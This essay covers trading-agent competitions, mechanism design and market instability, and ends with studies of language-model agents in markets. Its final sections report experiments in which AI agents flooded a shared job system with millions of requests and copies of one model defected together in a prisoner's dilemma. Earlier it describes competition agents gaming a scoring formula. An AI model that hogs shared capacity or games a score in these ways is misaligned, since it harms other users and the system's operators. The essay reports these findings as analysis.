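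Botticelli had also sent large requests on day 0, but it rejected every offer and then waited. Its components arrived on day 160 on average, too late to earn much. Even so, it finished ahead of two agents that had bought far more.

Deep Maize, which had blocked rivals' orders in 2003, was among the worst affected. It bought 90% of its processors on day 0, hardly reordered the next day, and then refused to pay much for the parts it was missing. It sold 33,166 computers and ended up with more than 12,000 spare processors. FreeAgent also bought its other parts gradually but accepted much higher prices, and it kept its factory supplied. Kiekintveld and his co-authors, members of the Michigan team that built Deep Maize, concluded that the agent had probably been too selective.

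SouthamptonSCM placed a large order on day 1 but still lost more than any other agent. Its early orders were badly mismatched and it never corrected them, so it finished with almost 44,000 other parts as well as its unsold processors. A second order was useful only if it supplied the parts an agent lacked.

It is less clear how much the block contributed to FreeAgent's own victory. FreeAgent spent about $1,480 on supplies for every computer it sold, compared with about $1,190 for UMTac-04. It made up the difference by charging about $1,810 a computer, while UMTac-04 charged about $1,480. Kiekintveld and colleagues regard FreeAgent's skill at finding profitable customers as its main strength. Mr.UMBC also sent some blocking requests, but gave them such low priority that they probably had no effect.

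### The same tactic with different results

Blocking seems to have affected sellers differently in the two years. In both, an agent tied up capacity it did not intend to buy and kept its rivals from ordering on day 0. This appears to have raised the agents' average profit in 2003, but in 2004 it left particular rivals with stock they couldn't use.

The blocker's choice of components may be part of the explanation. Deep Maize blocked every kind, so a rival that failed to get motherboards had often failed to get processors too, and had less money tied up. FreeAgent did not block processors, and four of its five rivals bought between 57% and 90% of theirs on day 0. If they then couldn't find the other parts, they were stuck with the most expensive component. The alternative to being blocked also matters, because in 2003 the unblocked agents were heading for a glut that cost them more than the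 block did.

The evidence for 2004 is weaker, because nobody replayed that final without the block. Its six agents averaged a profit of about $1.7 million despite the block, and Deep Maize and SouthamptonSCM made mistakes of their own. The results support the claim that FreeAgent's tactic hurt those two agents, but they don't show that the six finalists would have earned more in total without it.

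### Who pays for the sellers' profits

Estelle and colleagues write that blocking improved profits for "the whole field", meaning the six manufacturers. Some of that improvement came at nobody's expense, because agents waste less money when they order fewer parts that they will never use.

Some of the gain from blocking probably came from customers. In a hypothetical example, a customer is willing to pay $1,500 for a computer, and sellers might accept $900 during a glut. If blocking prevents the glut and the price stays at $1,100, the seller gains $200 at the customer's expense. The tournament would have recorded only the seller's gain, because its customers were simulated and had no scores.

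In *Market Efficiency, Sales Competition, and the Bullwhip Effect*, Jordan, Kiekintveld and colleagues estimated everyone's combined gains as a share of the value a central planner could have created with full knowledge of demand and supplier capacity. In 2004 this share fell from 73.1% in the semifinals to 54.3% in the final. Efficiency would normally rise as weaker agents drop out, and it did the following year. Jordan and colleagues cautiously attribute the 2004 fall to FreeAgent's blocking. For comparison, six copies of the basic sample agent supplied with the game reached 54.4% under the 2005 rules.

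They also estimated who received the value. From the semifinals to the final, customers' share rose slightly from 51% to 53%, manufacturers' share fell from 33% to 9%, and suppliers' share rose from 16% to 38%. The total value fell, however. Multiplying the shares by the efficiency figures suggests that customers received roughly 37% of the achievable value in the semifinals and 29% in the final, while suppliers received roughly 12% and then 21%. Suppliers, whose capacity FreeAgent had tied up, were the only group that gained. The two rounds had different agents and different demand, so the block may not account for all of this shift.

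The same method can't show whether Deep Maize's customers paid more in 2003, because Jordan and colleagues report a single figure for the blocked and unblocked heats of that year's second semifinal. Efficiency was slightly higher in the final (60.1%) than in the semifinal (56.3%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

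## What happened when organisers changed the rules

For the 2004 season, the organisers of TAC SCM changed several rules to discourage the huge first-day orders that had dominated the previous year. The agents kept placing them, and in games without blocking they ordered 14% more components on day 0 than in 2003.

Kiekintveld and colleagues analyse this kind of repair as a game in two stages. The organiser sets a rule, such as the cost of storing components, and the agents see it and then choose their strategies simultaneously. The organiser should therefore judge a rule by what agents will do once they have adapted to it. If θ is the rule, *s*\*(θ) an equilibrium among the agents under that rule, and *W* the organiser's measure of success, the task is to choose the θ that maximises *W*(*s*\*(θ), θ). A rule may have several equilibria, and the organiser can't choose which one the agents will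 reach, so Kiekintveld and colleagues score each rule by its worst equilibrium.

A new charge can weaken an incentive without changing what anyone does. In a hypothetical case where an agent gains $5 million by ordering early and the charge takes $3 million of that, the agent will still order early because it comes out $2 million ahead.

### Storage costs in the 2004 supply-chain game

The organisers wanted entrants to work on scheduling factories, bidding for customers and managing stock. The rush on day 0 distracted them from this and made the results depend heavily on luck. For 2004 the organisers revised the suppliers' pricing formula and began charging agents for storage. They also divided customers into three segments, for low-, mid- and high-range computers, each with its own level of demand.

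First-day orders remained very high in the qualifying round. The organisers then multiplied storage costs by five for the rest of the tournament, to an average of 100% a year, but this didn't stop the early ordering either.

One reason is that buying early was still cheap. In the 2004 final, Deep Maize bought most of its processors on day 0 and paid an average of 58% of the base price for them, while Botticelli waited and paid 74%. On a processor with a base price of $200, that is a saving of $32. If a year's storage costs 100% of the base price, storing the processor costs about 91 cents a day, so buying early saves money unless the processor is stored for more than 35 days. At a fifth of that rate, the limit would be 176 days.

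Agents could also avoid much of the storage charge because it applied to the stock they held, not to the orders they had placed. Deep Maize spread its first-day requests over different delivery dates. UMTac-04 placed almost all its orders in the first two days, yet its components arrived on day 94 on average, compared with day 95 for FreeAgent, which ordered most of its parts later. UMTac-04 paid $1.83 million more for storage than FreeAgent but $13.73 million less for supplies, and it sold slightly more computers. The comparison is extreme because FreeAgent had given up cheap first-day purchases of most parts to block its rivals.

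Entrants discovered early ordering during the 2003 season and could plan for it from the start in 2004, so the 14% increase doesn't mean that the new rules made the tactic more attractive.

### Looking for a cost that would have worked

Kiekintveld and colleagues tested whether any storage cost would have been high enough to deter large first-day orders. They made six versions of Deep Maize that differed only in their first-day orders, which were between 0 and 1.5 times the agent's usual request of 11,800 units of each component from each supplier. They then simulated games at five storage costs, from zero to 200% a year.

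Six agents choosing among six versions can form 462 combinations, and each storage cost needs its own set of results. The team ran 2,670 games over six months and covered about a tenth of the possibilities. It began with ten random combinations at each storage cost, then repeatedly took the most stable combination found so far and simulated one agent switching to another version. The goal was to find near-equilibria, in which no agent could gain more than $2.5 million by switching. As a check, the researchers also fitted three statistical models to the random combinations and calculated which strategies would be stable under each.

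All the methods showed that higher storage costs reduce early ordering, but not by enough. The table gives the estimates as the number of units of each component that the six agents together ordered from each supplier on day 0.

| Annual storage cost | Estimated first-day orders |
| --- | --- |
| 100% (average in the 2004 tournament) | 35,400 to 53,100 |
| 320% | 31,860 to 38,940 |
| Researchers' target | below 23,600 |

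At a storage cost of 100%, the estimated early orders amount to between a third and a half of everything a supplier could make in the game. The real agents ordered somewhat more than the upper estimate, so some may have ordered too much, but heavy early ordering was a rational response to the rules.

With the storage charge at 320%, orders were still above the target and only slightly lower than at 200%, and agents almost always lost money. The researchers had chosen 320% because a straight line through their earlier results suggested that orders would fall to the target at that point. The charge falls on every agent that keeps parts for its factory, including those that buy sensibly through the year, so raising it further would have ruined the game before it brought orders down to the target.

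The 2003 experiment suggests a reason for the diminishing effect. Agents in it gained from ordering early only until four of the six were doing so. If a storage charge leads one agent to order less early, early ordering becomes more profitable for the others, and they may place some of the early orders it gave up.

*Empirical Mechanism Design*, a companion study by Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006), concluded that no reasonable setting would have been likely to achieve what the organisers wanted.

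### Changing how suppliers behave

If no storage cost could solve the problem, the organisers had to change something else. In *Negotiation Mechanism for TAC SCM Component Market*, Zhang (2005) argued that the problem was how suppliers operated, and that adjusting the numbers in their formulas would not fix it. A supplier's capacity drifted at random, regardless of demand or price, so a surge of orders never led it to make more.

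Zhang proposed suppliers that raise production when their selling prices are high, bargain with buyers, and promise only what they are sure they can make. The proposed pricing formula also factored in all of that day's requests from buyers. For example, agents might ask a supplier on day 0 for a total of 8,000 units, to be delivered in 41 days. If the supplier can guarantee 250 units a day, the requests would use up 80% of the 10,000 units it can guarantee over 40 days of production. Its discount would then be 10%, instead of the 50% every agent would have received under the 2003 formula.

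Basing each quote on everyone's requests would have removed much of the first-day bargain, but it might also have let agents push up their rivals' prices by requesting components they didn't want. When capacity is short, suppliers in Zhang's design would favour small requests and buyers that usually honour their offers, but no buyer has a record on day 0.

The organisers made deeper changes to the suppliers' behaviour for 2005. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* (Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2007) reports that these changes appear to have greatly reduced the importance of first-day orders.

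### Hotel auctions in the travel game

In the 2000 travel game, the organisers had the opposite problem, because agents bid too late. Each of eight hotel auctions sold 16 rooms for one night. The 16 highest bids won, and every winner paid the 16th-highest bid. Agents could not withdraw a bid or resell a room, so an early bid committed an agent to a room it might not need. An early bid also gave rivals information about what the agent wanted.

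The organisers expected agents to delay bidding and tried to prevent it by ruling that an auction could close early after a random period without bids. Wellman and colleagues, who ran the event, report that agents responded by raising the price by the smallest permitted amount at regular intervals. This kept the auctions open until serious bidding began just before the end of the 15-minute game.

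Late bidding became expensive once agents combined it with very high bids. Greenwald and Stone (2001) explain in *Autonomous Bidding Agents in the Trading Agent Competition* that if an agent has bought a client's flights and lacks only a room, it will lose the whole trip without one. The room is then worth about as much as the trip, or roughly $1,000. Few agents bid that much in the preliminary rounds, but those that did generally beat the others, because they won every room they bid for and paid far less than they had offered.

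Most agents then adopted the same strategy for the competition itself. When a hotel received more than 16 bids of around $1,000, the price rose to that level, and many agents finished games with negative scores. An agent that had spent $600 on a client's flights and then paid $1,000 for a room would lose $600 on a trip worth $1,000. As with first-day orders in the supply-chain game, the strategy was profitable only while few agents used it.

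For 2001, the organisers shortened the game to 12 minutes and closed the hotel auctions one at a time, in random order. The first closed after four minutes, and another closed each minute until the last closed after eleven. Any open auction might close next, so an agent had to keep a bid in every auction where it wanted a room.

In 2001 the organisers also gave agents a reason to buy flights early. In 2000 flight prices had been as likely to fall as to rise, so waiting cost nothing on average. Agents bought their flights between five minutes and 30 seconds before the end of the game. In 2001 prices tended to rise, at a different rate for each flight. Every 30 to 40 seconds the price changed by a random amount between −$10 and an upper limit, which started at $10 and rose during the game to a final value between $10 and $90. For a flight with a final limit of $50, the expected increase over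 the game was about $200.

Several agents responded by buying all their flights immediately. CaiserSose and livingagents did so about one minute into the game on average, while ATTac weighed the cost of waiting against the value of learning more about hotel prices and bought after about two minutes.

Agents still bid late for hotels, but now they did so within each minute, typically calculating for most of it and sending their bids just before it ended. Waiting still helped, but agents now had to bid seriously throughout the game, and everyone saw new prices once a minute.

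The 2001 rule probably worked better because agents had no control over when auctions closed. In 2000, they could keep an auction open by placing a tiny bid. However, Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that real markets don't typically close auctions at random, so the 2001 game is a weaker guide to how agents would time their bids in an ordinary auction with a fixed deadline.

### Competing exchanges and the scoring formula

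Entrants in the 2007 market design game ran competing exchanges. The game tested a different kind of rule, the formula that determines the winner. Simulated traders chose an exchange each day, mostly based on their past profits.

An exchange's score for a day was the sum of its share of the profits, its share of the traders and the proportion of its orders that it matched. An exchange with 20% of the profits and 15% of the traders that matched 90% of its orders scored 1.25 out of 3. The organisers kept the scored days secret to encourage exchanges to operate sustainably.

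Matching more orders doesn't always make a better market. Suppose two buyers bid 150 and 100, and two sellers ask 60 and 120:

| Aim | Trades | Orders matched | Traders' total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greatest gain | 150 with 60 | 50% | 90 |
| Most trades | 150 with 120, and 100 with 60 | 100% | 70 |

An exchange that aims for the most trades doubles its matching score but reduces the traders' total gain by 20. If each pair trades at the midpoint, the buyer who bid 150 has a good reason to go elsewhere, because their profit falls from 45 under the first method to 15 under the second.

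Niu and colleagues replayed the tournament with eight of the entries and 400 simulated traders, in ten 500-day games. Two entries, Mertacor and IAMwildCAT, matched extra orders to raise their scores, but their results were very different.

Mertacor used this matching rule all the time. Its market was much less efficient than the others, many of the traders with the most to gain from trading left, and it finished last with 100 points. The matching rule wasn't the only cause, because Mertacor also had a fault that prevented some traders from improving their bids after a failed match.

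IAMwildCAT, the tournament's winner, came first again with 240 points. It matched orders efficiently in the early rounds of each day, when most of the valuable trades took place, and tried to increase the number of trades only in later rounds. After day 150 it spent more of each day increasing the number of trades, and matched nearly all its orders. Its efficiency fell by 5%, but its best traders stayed because most of them had already traded before the switch each day. Pursuing a higher score therefore worked, provided that it had little effect on the traders who could hurt the exchange by leaving.

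Entrants also exploited the timing of the game. Many charged little at first to attract traders, and IAMwildCAT and another entry, jackaroo, raised their fees sharply in the last days, when losing traders no longer mattered. They made huge profits but gained few points, because the scoring formula counted only an exchange's share of each day's profits, which limited it to one point a day for profit.

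The best design in the experiments was MetroCat, a sample exchange that nobody had entered, although the organisers had given all entrants its code. It charged low fees and accepted an order only if recent trading suggested a better than even chance of a match. Niu and colleagues found that it beat each of the eight entries in one-on-one games and concluded that an entrant could probably have won the tournament by submitting it unchanged.

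MetroCat succeeded partly because of how the organisers defined their measures. A trader who registered with an exchange counted towards its market share even if the exchange refused the trader's orders, and refused orders didn't count as failures to match. MetroCat charged no registration fee, so traders with little prospect of a deal had no reason to leave. It could therefore improve two of its three scores without arranging any more trades. This need not harm the market, because most of those traders would not have found a partner anyway. But it makes a high score poor evidence that an exchange serves its traders well.

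### Testing a rule before using it

An organiser could test for these problems before a rule goes live. They would list the candidate rules and a set of strategies, including the abuses they fear, and simulate how agents would respond to each rule. They would then add any new strategy that does well against the resulting equilibrium and simulate again. They would adopt a rule only if even its worst equilibrium was acceptable.

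The main difficulty in comparing rules is computing time. Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman estimated that each game of TAC SCM, the supply-chain tournament, takes more than seven processor-hours, because the server and each agent need their own processor. Running thirty games for each of the 462 combinations of six strategies would take about 97,000 processor-hours, and an organiser would have to run them all again for each rule. The researchers cut this to about 11,800 processor-hours by having each pair of agents choose one strategy, which leaves only 56 combinations. They expected similar results but had not checked this for TAC SCM.

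Other researchers have automated the search for good rules. Vorobeychik, Reeves and Wellman (2012), in *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*, applied the same two-stage model and used an optimisation program to search for the best rule in several types of two-player game. Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Mechanism Design*, estimated the equilibria from simulations and used the results so far to decide which settings to try next. In their survey of empirical game analysis, Wellman and colleagues expect machine learning to extend such methods to more complicated games.

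Areyan Viqueira and colleagues assume that agents play close to an equilibrium, but the agents in the 2004 supply-chain tournament give reason to doubt that assumption. They ordered more on day 0 than the highest estimate from the simulations, so an organiser relying on those simulations would have underestimated the problem.

Strategies that nobody thought to include are a more serious problem. The storage-cost study helped explain early ordering, but none of its six versions of Deep Maize could have shown what FreeAgent's blocking would do in the final. A test of the 2000 hotel rule would have exposed the flaw only if someone had written an agent that kept auctions open with tiny bids. Although a single profitable abuse is enough to prove that a rule is exploitable, a rule that passes every test may still be unsafe.

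Trial rounds with outside entrants help organisers test new rules, because the entrants bring ideas that the organisers lack. The 2004 qualifying round showed that first-day ordering had continued under the new rules. But entrants have good reason to save their best tactics for the rounds that count. Deep Maize first blocked its rivals' orders in the second semifinal in 2003, too late for the organisers to change that season's rules.

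## Dependence on the other agents, and market instability

A strategy that wins one tournament can do badly in another with identical rules, because its earnings depend on what the other agents do. In the Santa Fe double auction of 1990, a program that stayed inactive most of the time beat 29 others. It relied on them to bargain, and the market worked poorly when researchers later let copies of it become the majority.

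This matters especially for language-model agents. Rival teams write the programs in a tournament, but many language-model agents may run on the same model, in which case they would share any bad trading habits.

### The program that waited

Most of the Santa Fe entrants turned their own intuition about markets into simple rules of thumb, while others programmed statistical forecasts or learning methods. Todd Kaplan, whose program came first, had it wait while the others negotiated. When buying, this sniper worked roughly as follows:

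1. Check the best bid, the best ask and the time remaining.
2. If the gap between bid and ask is wide and there is plenty of time, do nothing.
3. If the gap is small or the market is about to close, outbid the current best buyer.
4. Accept the seller's ask.

Under the Santa Fe rules, only the holder of the best bid could accept an ask, so the program had to outbid its rival before it could buy. To sell, it had to undercut the best ask before it could accept a bid. *BSE* (2018), which describes a simulated stock exchange, includes a simplified sniper that times its quotes only by the clock. It waits, then improves on the best price by increasing amounts as time runs out.

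Suppose a seller has lowered its ask from 220 to 155, and a buyer that values the item at 200 has raised its bid from 90 to 150. A sniper that also values the item at 200 bids 152, becomes the best bidder and accepts the ask of 155. It earns 45, and the buyer that spent several rounds bringing the price down gets nothing.

The runner-up used a very similar rule. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009), a survey of research on trading programs, attributes the sniper's success to its patience, which let it profit from the other agents' skill and mistakes.

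Sniping did little damage in such a varied field. Rust and colleagues reported that prices still typically settled at the competitive level. Efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that traders realise, was at first somewhat lower than in laboratory markets with human traders. It was around 97% without the programs that had finished last, so weak programs seem to have caused much of the inefficiency.

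### When everyone waits

The sniper's rule depends on another agent narrowing the gap. For example, a market might have three buyers, who value an item at 200, 180 and 160, and three sellers, whose costs are 100, 120 and 140. If all six trade, their total gain is 540 − 360 = 180, regardless of who trades with whom. Only one pair can trade at each step.

| Behaviour | Trades | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
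| All six bargain from the start | 3 | 180 |
| One buyer and one seller wait, and the other four bargain | 3 | 180 |
| All six wait until there is time for only one trade | 1 | at most 100 |
| All six wait for the gap to narrow and ignore the clock | 0 | 0 |

A few snipers change who gets the gains without reducing the total. When everyone snipes, most of the gains disappear, and the traders who rush in at the end have no earlier bids from which to judge a reasonable price.

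Rust, Miller and Palmer tested this by letting the population evolve, so that programs became more or less common depending on how much they earned. According to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*, snipers did better than the other types when all were about equally common, but efficiency was low once snipers were the majority. The population then went through cycles of ups and downs.

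Invented payoffs show how such a cycle can arise. Let *p* be the share of snipers, and suppose a sniper earns 12 − 12*p* and a bargainer earns 8 − 4*p*. When 10% of traders are snipers, a sniper earns 10.8 and a bargainer 7.6, so more traders switch to sniping. At 50%, both earn 6, which is less than the 8 that everyone would earn without snipers. At 80%, a sniper earns 2.4 and a bargainer 4.8. If traders copy whichever strategy earned more last time, the share of snipers can overshoot 50%, fall back and rise again.

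### Later rivals and other test problems

The sniper also did worse than two newer bargaining programs, GD and ZIP, in experiments the survey describes, where Tesauro and Das tested several strategies. GD and ZIP did better both when a single trader used a different strategy from everyone else in the market and when the market was divided equally between two strategies.

GD uses recent bids and trades to estimate the chance that someone will accept each possible price. It then picks the price with the highest expected profit, which is that chance multiplied by the profit from the deal. For example, a buyer with a value of 200 might have an 80% chance of a deal at 155, for an expected profit of 36, and a 50% chance at 140, for an expected profit of 30, so GD would bid 155 rather than 140. A simple rule had beaten this kind of statistical forecasting in Santa Fe, but that result does not show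 that simple rules beat forecasting in general.

Walsh and colleagues, also covered in the survey, mapped how every possible mix of GD, ZIP and snipers would change if traders gradually switched to whichever strategy paid best. The population could reach either of two stable end points, depending on the starting mix. When the researchers transferred a small part of the other two strategies' payoffs to GD, GD won from most starting mixes. A modest improvement to one strategy could therefore change which one takes over the market.

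A ranking can depend on the test problems as well as the opponents. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* cites a case from ANAC, the automated negotiation competition. A program called MiCRO, which neither learns nor models its opponent, beat the strongest entrants from four years of the competition by exploiting regularities in the standard negotiation problems. Its record is good evidence about those problems, but weaker evidence about how MiCRO would bargain over something else.

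### The Supply Chain Management League

ANAC's Supply Chain Management League, in which each agent runs a factory, shows how much results vary in a more complicated market. The organisers set the contracts that bring raw materials into the simulated economy and take finished goods out, and agents can't renegotiate them. Pairs of agents negotiate all the trades in between privately.

Under the rules in ANAC's call for entries, the two sides take turns making offers. An agent can accept an offer, make a counteroffer or walk away, and the talks fail if they reach the deadline without a deal. Agents know their partners' names, so they can learn during a simulation who is a tough negotiator. The organisers reset the agents between simulations, so they carry nothing over.

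*[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) describes the league's two tracks, OneShot and Standard. In both, an agent that breaks a contract pays a penalty. The last three rows of the table give figures for the top-ranked agents in the latest standings, taken from ANAC's *Tournament 19203 Results* for OneShot and its corresponding page for Standard.

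| | OneShot | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goods | perish each day | can be stored, at a cost |
| Contract terms | price and quantity | price, quantity and delivery date |
| An agent negotiates | purchases or sales | both |
| Top agent's score | 10,575 | 8,798 |
| Standard deviation | 836 | 4,933 |
| Worst result | 7,403 | −6,309 |

A score of 10,000 probably means a factory finished with as much money as it started. The default Standard agent never scores more than that, and several other agents have a median of exactly 10,000. On this reading, the best Standard agent, HorizonAwareAgent, loses money on average and ended its worst simulation in debt. The best OneShot agent usually makes a small profit but loses money in some simulations.

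The difference between the tracks makes sense because a OneShot agent that buys too much one day loses money only on that day, whereas a Standard agent may pay to store the surplus for weeks, or promise a delivery that depends on a supplier also delivering. The top twelve OneShot agents are within 239 points of one another, so their order means little. CodexAgent's OneShot version ranks eighth, and its Standard version ranks last.

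Rankings also change over the years. Entrants can read the code of past agents and build on it, and Aydoğan and colleagues report that from 2020 every finalist could beat the previous year's winner. That pattern began to break in 2025, when the 2024 OneShot winner competed again and scored 1.0915, slightly more than the best new agent's 1.0896. The rules hadn't changed since 2024, so designers may have been running out of easy improvements.

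For the second year running, the winners relied on rules of thumb specific to the game and made little use of elaborate models of their opponents. AS0, which won the Standard track in 2025, set its minimum prices to cover the expected costs of manufacturing and storage. ANAC's *Supply Chain Management League* (2026) lists an agent of the same name, apparently last year's winner, in tenth place out of 22. The other agents have changed, so the lower rank does not necessarily mean that AS0's strategy has become worse.

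### What counts as instability

A market is unstable when the agents' reactions to one another push its results far from what supply and demand would lead one to expect, or make them swing widely while supply and demand stay the same. Instability takes four main forms:

| Form | What happens | What to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure to trade | Agents hold out, and profitable deals don't happen | Completed trades as a share of possible trades |
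| Price swings | The same good sells at very different prices within a short time | Variation between successive prices |
| Shared losses | Each agent's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off | The agents' combined profit |
| Congestion | Agents send more requests than the system can handle | The share of requests that succeed |

Market instability can take the form of a failure to trade, as in the market of snipers, or of shared losses, as with early ordering in the 2003 supply-chain tournament. One form can lead to another. In that tournament, early ordering also congested the suppliers, and the resulting shortages of matching parts added to the losses.

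Inefficiency is a broader idea than instability. A market is inefficient whenever traders miss some of the possible gains, even if it is stable. For example, the same few sellers might charge too much every day, so that 10% of the gains are consistently lost. Sellers who match one another's high prices can also keep a market very stable at the buyers' expense.

The usual measure of price dispersion in double auctions doesn't distinguish between prices that fluctuate around the equilibrium and prices that stay at a constant distance from it. The measure is α = 100 × σ₀ / *P*₀, where *P*₀ is the equilibrium price and σ₀ is the typical distance of actual prices from it (the square root of the average squared difference). If the equilibrium is $2.00 and prices alternate between $1.80 and $2.20, α is 10. If every trade takes place at $2.20, α is also 10, although the price never changes.

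Losses don't prove instability either. In one run of the Standard track, 22 agents with different strategies had almost the same worst result, between −15,306 and −15,144, most likely because one of the simulated markets was so unfavourable that no agent could do well in it. To blame the agents' behaviour, one would have to show that they would have lost less in the same market by acting differently, as the Michigan team showed for early ordering.

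### Copies that act alike

Many language-model agents are likely to run on the same model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of agents running on the company's Claude models worked, traded and competed with one another. Anthropic found that the agents often did the same thing in situations where people would have made a wide range of choices.

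When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to build something impressive, and over half wrote either a compiler or a program that draws images by tracing rays of light. Being able to talk to one another didn't lead them to choose different projects, and agents with similar projects ran into similar problems.

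Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their model, the software around it and the information it receives. When all three are similar, the agents make similar decisions, and if one makes a mistake, many others probably will too.

The effect on a market can be large even if no agent becomes more likely to make the mistake. Suppose each of *n* agents rushes to place an order with probability *q*, and the correlation between any two agents' decisions is ρ. The variance of the number that rush is

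*nq*(1 − *q*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

If each of 100 agents has a 10% chance of rushing, an average of ten rush whether or not their decisions are correlated. The standard deviation is 3 if they decide independently, almost 14 if their decisions have a correlation of only 0.2, and 30 if all the agents are identical. A supplier that can handle 20 orders at once would be overwhelmed less than once in a thousand times by independent agents, but one time in ten by identical ones.

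Anthropic saw congestion in an experiment where agents managed jobs for a computer system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up background programs that each requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. At 30 requests a second each, 22 such programs would send that many in about an hour.

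Each agent had a reason to do this. If the others ask once a minute, an agent that asks 30 times a second will nearly always be first when a slot opens. Once they all do it, none has an advantage and the system spends its time turning requests away. The same thing happened with early ordering in 2003, among programs written by many different teams, so the queue result doesn't show that sharing a model caused the congestion. Testing a group of different models would help to show whether it did, although a shared model probably makes it more likely that all the agents discover the same tactic at once.

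Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can earn more in a given round by defecting, but all earn less if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. The agents, which could communicate, settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

As with the two sellers in the earlier example, an agent gains most by defecting when the others don't, so copies of one model that defect in the same round all end up worse off. Anthropic mentions this result only briefly and doesn't give the payoffs or the number of runs, so the result is better evidence that such a collapse can happen than of how often it does.

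### Language models in a double auction

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* tests whether markets of copies of one model reach the competitive price. It repeats an experiment that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962, with language models in place of people. The 11 buyers and 11 sellers have private limits (the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept) that run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of $0.25. In equilibrium the price is $2.00 and six pairs trade, for a total gain of $7.50.

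Each experiment has five rounds of up to 300 turns. On each turn the software picks a random trader, who can improve on their own side's best price or accept the other side's. The researchers prompt the model to maximise its profit and give it the history of earlier offers. They ran ten experiments with each of three models. The table shows the averages for the first and last rounds.

| Traders | Trades | Price dispersion (α) | Efficiency |
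| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 → 3.5 | 20.1 → 15.6 | 47% → 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 → 4.1 | 24.7 → 28.1 | 83% → 72% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 → 6.2 | 27.6 → 11.7 | 79% → 91% |
| Smith's human traders | 5 → 6 | 11.8 → 3.5 | not given |

None of the models fully converged on the equilibrium. GPT-5.4 mini came closest. Its average price fell from $2.33 to $2.13, and its efficiency rose in almost every round. The two larger models showed no steady improvement. In the fourth round, GPT-5.4 traders realised only 36% of the possible gains, or $2.70 out of $7.50.

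GPT-5.4's problem was mainly that its agents made too few trades. They typically improved the best price by one cent at a time, and nearly all refused to accept the other side's price until the gap had almost closed. At a cent a turn, closing a $1 gap takes 100 of the 300 turns, so there is time for only about three trades. The outcome was similar to that with snipers, even though these agents kept making offers.

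*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* acknowledges that a longer round would probably have produced more trades. It still treats slow convergence as a real drawback, because traders miss gains and get less reliable prices in the meantime. The human benchmark is also limited, since Smith's figures appear to come from a single session.

Another benchmark makes the models' results look worse. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* summarises experiments by Gode and Sunder in which programs chose prices at random, subject only to the rule that they could not trade at a loss. Their efficiency was between 97.1% and 99.9% in five markets, about the same as that of human traders. The markets and time limits differed from those in the language-model study, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, random traders sometimes make generous offers by accident, and more such offers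 could help a market in which every trader holds out for the last cent.

### A town where prices stayed put

A market can also respond too little. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 language-model agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara, Nepal, with software tracking every rupee. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses and could set prices and wages.

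The researchers compared two-week simulations in which a tourist arrived every two hours on average with others in which six arrived every hour. With 12 times as many arrivals, the businesses' total revenue was 4.62 times as high. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each of them took in about three times as much.

Workers received hardly any of this. Their total wages were only 3% higher, which could be due to chance, and their share of revenue fell from 90% to 20%. Owners changed the prices of about 0.3% of the 3,981 items on sale, whether there were few tourists or many.

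In a separate test, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. Almost two weeks later, these agents still had about 97% of the money. Human households typically spend between 20% and 50% of a windfall.

This economy did not meet the definition of instability above, because trade continued and prices barely moved. But that doesn't mean it worked well. When a price never changes, agents can't use it to tell that rooms are scarce or that more workers are needed. The job queue failed in the opposite way, because agents there reacted to scarcity so strongly that they blocked the system.

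The simulation's design explains part of the result. Every item began with a price, which changed only if an owner chose to use a separate tool. Agents used that tool about 18 times in a typical run, out of some 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues did not test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would have changed their behaviour. They also used fairly small models, so stronger ones might run the town differently.

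When the researchers replaced Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b and kept everything else the same, the median agent's wealth fell by 23%, and the share of agents that moved into a different fifth of the wealth ranking rose by 62%. Removing the agents' memory had no clear effect on the economy, but that comparison used only six pairs of runs.

Both models failed to adapt to one kind of congestion. The software limited how many conversations an agent could join, and about 95% or more of invitations to talk failed, mostly because of this limit. Agents kept sending invitations even though they received a plain explanation thousands of times. Because the researchers set the limit, the failure rate is weak evidence of the models' social skills, but the same failure to adjust could cause problems in markets where agents must share limited capacity.

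Short tests can also give a false impression of stability. Over two weeks the agents' wealth ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.96 between the start and the end. The correlation was 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 after 26, although only one simulation ran for 26 weeks.

### Would a mixture of models be steadier?

Most of the language-model evidence comes from groups of agents that all run the same model, and real markets should be more varied. Anthropic expects agents outside its experiments to behave less alike, because they will have different information and presumably won't all be Claude, but still much more alike than people in the same situation.

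The same model can behave differently in different circumstances. Over 90% of the improvements GPT-5.4 mini made as a seller were a single cent, while nearly 40% of those it made as a buyer were more than 25 cents. Its market also came closest to equilibrium, perhaps because the buyers were willing to close the gap. That explanation is tentative, since there are only three models to compare.

Agents can also learn to divide up work. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents with the same instructions searched for security flaws in 15 software projects. They shared a forum, built their own tools and came to specialise in different types of flaw. Unlike traders, they had a common goal and gained nothing by hindering one another.

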